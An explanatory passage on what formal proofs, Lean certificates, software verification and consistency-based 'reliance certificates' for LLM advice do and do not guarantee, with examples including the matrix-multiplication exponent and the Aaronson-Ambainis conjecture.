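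*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why people should use that command. It presents a very short proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a string of text. For an impossibly distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Together, these results "proved" that an empty string was not empty, a contradiction from which any statement can be derived, including the theorem.

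The kernel had no fault. The trick relied on an option that lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so anyone who accepts the proof must also trust the compiler. Lean's list of axioms showed a fourth entry for this. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days, but the episode shows that a check mark alone doesn't guarantee a sound proof.

A mistaken formal statement is harder to notice, because the kernel has nothing to check it against. Suppose someone asks for a proof that a sorting program works, and defines "works" as never putting a shorter word after a longer one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this definition, so Lean could accept a correct proof that it works. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write programs and prove them correct in Lean. They found that the formal description of what the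 program should do was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 entries, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. Whether an entry is wrong can be disputed, because an instruction in English can have more than one defensible formal reading.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, along with a Lean version of the result. The usual way to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications, so its exponent is 3. Mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For n = 10,000, an exponent of 3 gives a trillion operations and 9/4 gives a billion, ignoring constant factors.

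OpenAI had already shown in October that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable for matrix multiplication, and several researchers then proved this in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result to other specialists. The November paper proves that no method can do better. It supposes that a faster method exists and shows that this method could repeatedly shrink a network for testing whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows.

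Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so someone judging the answer by its plausibility would have had a reason to reject it. The paper is 111 pages long and few people can assess it, but the file containing the formal statement is short and readable. According to Maier, the file defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one unit, and requires the output to equal the product of the matrices exactly. It defines the exponent as the lowest rate of growth that such programs can approach, and gives its value as 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system in which ordinary arithmetic works. A tool called Comparator is designed to check that a Lean proof establishes exactly a given statement and uses only the three standard axioms.

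You can also see from that file that the Lean theorem covers only programs without division, whereas the paper's main theorem allows it. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change it over infinite fields, such as the real numbers.

The more important omission is the paper's minimum for each size of matrix, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. The Lean theorem covers the exponent but not this figure, so anyone who cites the 500 million is relying on the written argument. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had Lean proofs, because they contained a sign error. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, so the exponent deserves more confidence than the exact minimum.

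Readers can also rely less on one kernel by running a proof through another. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a rebuild of 592 modules of OpenAI's Lean code. Two checkers, one written in C++ and the other in Rust, accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems involved. Separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug, but both would still accept a valid proof of a formal statement that didn't mean what people thought it meant.

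### A proof that people have understood

A proof checker can certify a proof well before anyone understands it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, some of them with Lean certificates. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. The model that finds a proof may also formalise it in Lean, as in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This does no harm as far as the steps are concerned, because the kernel checks them, but a person should still read the statement being proved.

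The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has had both kinds of check. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009 to find out whether quantum computers have a large advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about a long list of random bits while looking up as few of the bits as possible.

A polynomial in those bits gives a quantum computer's chance of answering yes, and its degree is at most twice the number of look-ups. The conjecture is that if the polynomial's value varies enough, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. If so, an ordinary computer could look up an influential bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until the answer hardly depended on the remaining bits. This would work for most inputs, and would take more look-ups than the quantum computer needs, but not exponentially more.

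A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026 with its own research system and an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone over and understood it.

The certificate and the experts guard against different errors. The certificate rules out gaps in the steps, which people can miss. In 2019, for example, Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that later turned out to be fallacious. The experts can tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove, and why it is true. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) rewrote the argument around four main steps and connected each to earlier mathematics. They used Anthropic's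 public models, so their check wasn't wholly separate from AI, but they had to follow the argument themselves to explain it.

Even a correct proof doesn't ensure that people will describe the theorem accurately. Aaronson describes a computer scientist who told 137,000 followers that the result had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. The result rules out only one type of advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring numbers, whose inputs are far from random. A chatbot could also cite a correct proof and misstate what it implies.

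### Proofs about software

A proof can also cover all the inputs that tests of a program miss. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian software news site, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Each specification required the program to handle every input of up to 64 megabytes, rather than only those the test tried. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof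 for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and in the process found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in a library called libexpat that reads a common file format, allowed certain inputs to make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

Even with the size limit, the proof covers far more files than anyone could test. A 64-megabyte file has more than 500 million bits, so the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits. But the proof doesn't cover a 65-megabyte file, and someone who uses the library for larger files would need to extend the proof or limit the file size.

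The guarantee is also limited to 239 entry points, which are particular ways into the code, in a modelled environment of RISC-V chips and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that its output is right. A library that unpacked every compressed file into the wrong text could still satisfy them. Proving that the output is right requires a specification of the right output. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved the output correct for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method with a published standard.

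A version of zlib written and verified in Lean shows where errors can remain after a proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing the program revealed a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write outside its allotted memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need in order to run. According to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, and the only two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered.

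This is a good result for the proofs, but a user runs the whole system, not just the verified part. It helps when developers list their assumptions. The list that the Ethereum Foundation reviewed, for example, includes the correctness of Lean's kernel, the step that extracts a formal model from the program, and the developers' translation of the official RISC-V specification. Testing remains useful after a proof because it can expose a false assumption.

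### Advice with no answer key

Many questions, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, have no register, test or theorem to settle them. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for a model's advice on such questions. The paper uses "warrant" more narrowly than most philosophers do, to mean the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. The certificate gives an estimate of this range, made by changing the question and checking whether the model's preference changes.

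| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the advice reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the model gets the same question ten more times | "Is a laptop or a tablet better for college students?" | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording or the order of the options | "Is a tablet or a laptop worse for college students?" | No Warrant |
| T2 | The situation becomes more specific | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
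| T3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts to a related one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

The earliest tier at which the advice reverses determines the category, and advice that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. When the T1 question is which option is worse, the model should name the one it didn't recommend.

A model may be right to reverse its choice from one run to the next if two options are nearly equal, and the person asking learns that the model has no strong basis for choosing either. A reversal at T2 is even more informative, because it shows the person which detail to settle before acting.

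Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 two-option questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the variations, and seven models answered them. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
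| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol reversed a quarter of its recommendations when the researchers merely repeated or rephrased the question. The certificate also flagged some advice that the models had given with high confidence. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but their advice failed T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its choice passed every tier.

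To test the categories, the researchers asked people the same 100 questions, and about 21 people answered each one. People tended to agree more on the questions where a model's advice got a higher category. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, and a statistically insignificant 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is moderate support for the categories at best, because people can agree on something false, and they may have learned it from the same sources as the model.

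A second test used 40 questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories. The models' categories matched the experts' in 30% to 60% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For 30 of the questions, the experts had also picked the better option. Whenever a model's advice on one of these was rated above No Warrant, it agreed with the experts' choice. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but 30 questions is a small sample, and advice can be compared with expert opinion only where experts have a settled view.

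Stable advice can still be wrong, because every tier only compares the model's answers with each other. Suppose a college will require tablet-only software next term, but the model's input doesn't mention this. If the model recommended a laptop in every run, for every kind of student, its advice would still qualify as Strong Warrant. The model would give the same advice whether or not the college required the software, just as a model can repeat the same wrong birthday every time.

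Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might get Strong Warrant for everything it recommends, so they suggest first trying a model on varied questions to see whether it gets different categories. They also point out that a certificate covers only the variations tested, and that an untested one might have reversed the advice.

The category also depends on the model. When two models were asked whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost, GPT-5.4 mini's advice received Strong Warrant, while GPT-5.6 Sol's received none. A manager who consulted only GPT-5.4 mini would have seen no sign of a problem. The certificate is therefore better at identifying fragile advice than at confirming that advice is good.

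| Check | What it compares | What a pass secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a cited source | The citation with a catalogue or archive | The source exists | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Reading the cited passage | The claim with the passage | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right and up to date |
| Consulting a separate record | The claim with a source that didn't copy the first | An error in the first source would probably have shown up | Errors that both sources share |
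| Running tests | The program's output with the required output | The program meets the test's rules on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and rules that nobody wrote |
| Checking a proof in Lean | Each step with the rules of logic | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Experts working through a proof | The argument and theorem with the original question | The theorem answers that question, as far as the experts can tell | Errors they overlook, and other people's misreadings |
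| Proving a property of software | A model of the program with a formal specification | The property holds for every input in the stated range | Larger inputs, other properties, and code outside the proof |
| Issuing a reliance certificate | The model's advice with its advice on related questions | The advice is stable across the variations tried | Whether the advice is right |
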